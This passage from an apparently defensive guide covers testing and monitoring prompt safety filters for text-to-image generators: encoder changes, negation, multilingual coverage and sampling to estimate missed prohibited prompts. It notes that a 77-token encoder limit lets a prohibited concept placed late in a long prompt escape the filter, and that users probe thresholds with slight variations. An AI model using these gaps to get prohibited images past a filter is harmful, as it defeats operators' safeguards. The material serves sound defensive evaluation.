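The builder should repeat the word-pair measurement on the new encoder, then rerun all five sets. The opposite and negated sets deserve the closest attention, because an encoder that handles negation better may let the operator change the threshold. Since the old and new filters are tested on the same prompts, only the prompts on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the new filter corrects 12 errors on opposites and makes 4 new ones. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time, so the improvement could be luck.

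Keeping the old CLIP filter in front of a new generator avoids retraining, and *SafeGuider* recommends this as an option. But the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one of Zeng and colleagues' example prompts has 170 words. Unless the filter splits such a prompt into pieces, it misses the end, which the generator does read. This is a serious drawback, so the test should include long prompts with the prohibited concept in different positions.

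New generators also have features that the old tests never covered. Some, such as i1, use a language model to expand a short prompt before generating the image. Lens does this in a separate module that an operator can replace without retraining the generator. The filter then has to check the expanded text as well as the user's, and it needs to be retested when the module is replaced, even if the encoder stays the same. Lens also accepts languages that were absent from its image training, because its language model can already process them, but a filter tested only in English may not work in those languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) is a useful model for a wider test because it covers the same kinds of example in ten languages and tests harmless and hateful negations separately.

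Better text encoders don't guarantee better pictures. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) suggests that much of the process of combining words into a scene happens in the image model. An encoder may therefore represent "a protest with no violence" correctly while the generator draws a fight, or represent it incorrectly while the generator draws a peaceful protest. Testing embeddings alone would miss both cases, so the evaluator should also generate pictures from a sample of each set.

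### Signs of failure after release

Users write prompts that no test set anticipated, and a supplier may update an encoder without notice. Several signs suggest that a filter has stopped working as expected:

- The filter gives different scores to a fixed set of test prompts that the operator reruns every day. Something in the system has changed.
- The image filter catches more pictures from prompts that the prompt filter allowed.
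- Reviewers overturn a growing share of blocks, especially in one language or on one subject.
- The filter blocks prompts with "no", "without" or a word such as "peaceful" far more often than similar prompts without them.
- Many allowed prompts score just below the threshold, or the same account submits slight variations after each refusal.
- Users report prohibited pictures that neither filter flagged.

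The total number of blocks is also worth watching, but it varies by chance. A service that expects 185 blocks in 10,000 requests a day will usually see between about 160 and 210, so a single day with 200 is only weak evidence of a change, while a week of such days is stronger evidence. The total can also stay steady when two changes offset each other, such as the filter blocking more harmless prompts and missing more prohibited ones.

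Misses are harder to measure than false positives because nobody reviews most allowed requests. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the filter allows 9,815, of which 14 are prohibited. A random review of 1,000 allowed requests would find one or two misses on average, and about a quarter of the time would find none. Reviewing more of the requests that score just below the threshold finds misses faster, but to estimate the overall rate, the operator then has to weight each reviewed request by the inverse of its chance of being picked. If reviewers read one in 10 of the requests just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, a miss from the first group counts as 10 and a miss from the second as 1,000. Reviewers still need to randomly sample the lower-scoring requests, because a violent prompt that the encoder places among harmless ones may score far below the threshold.
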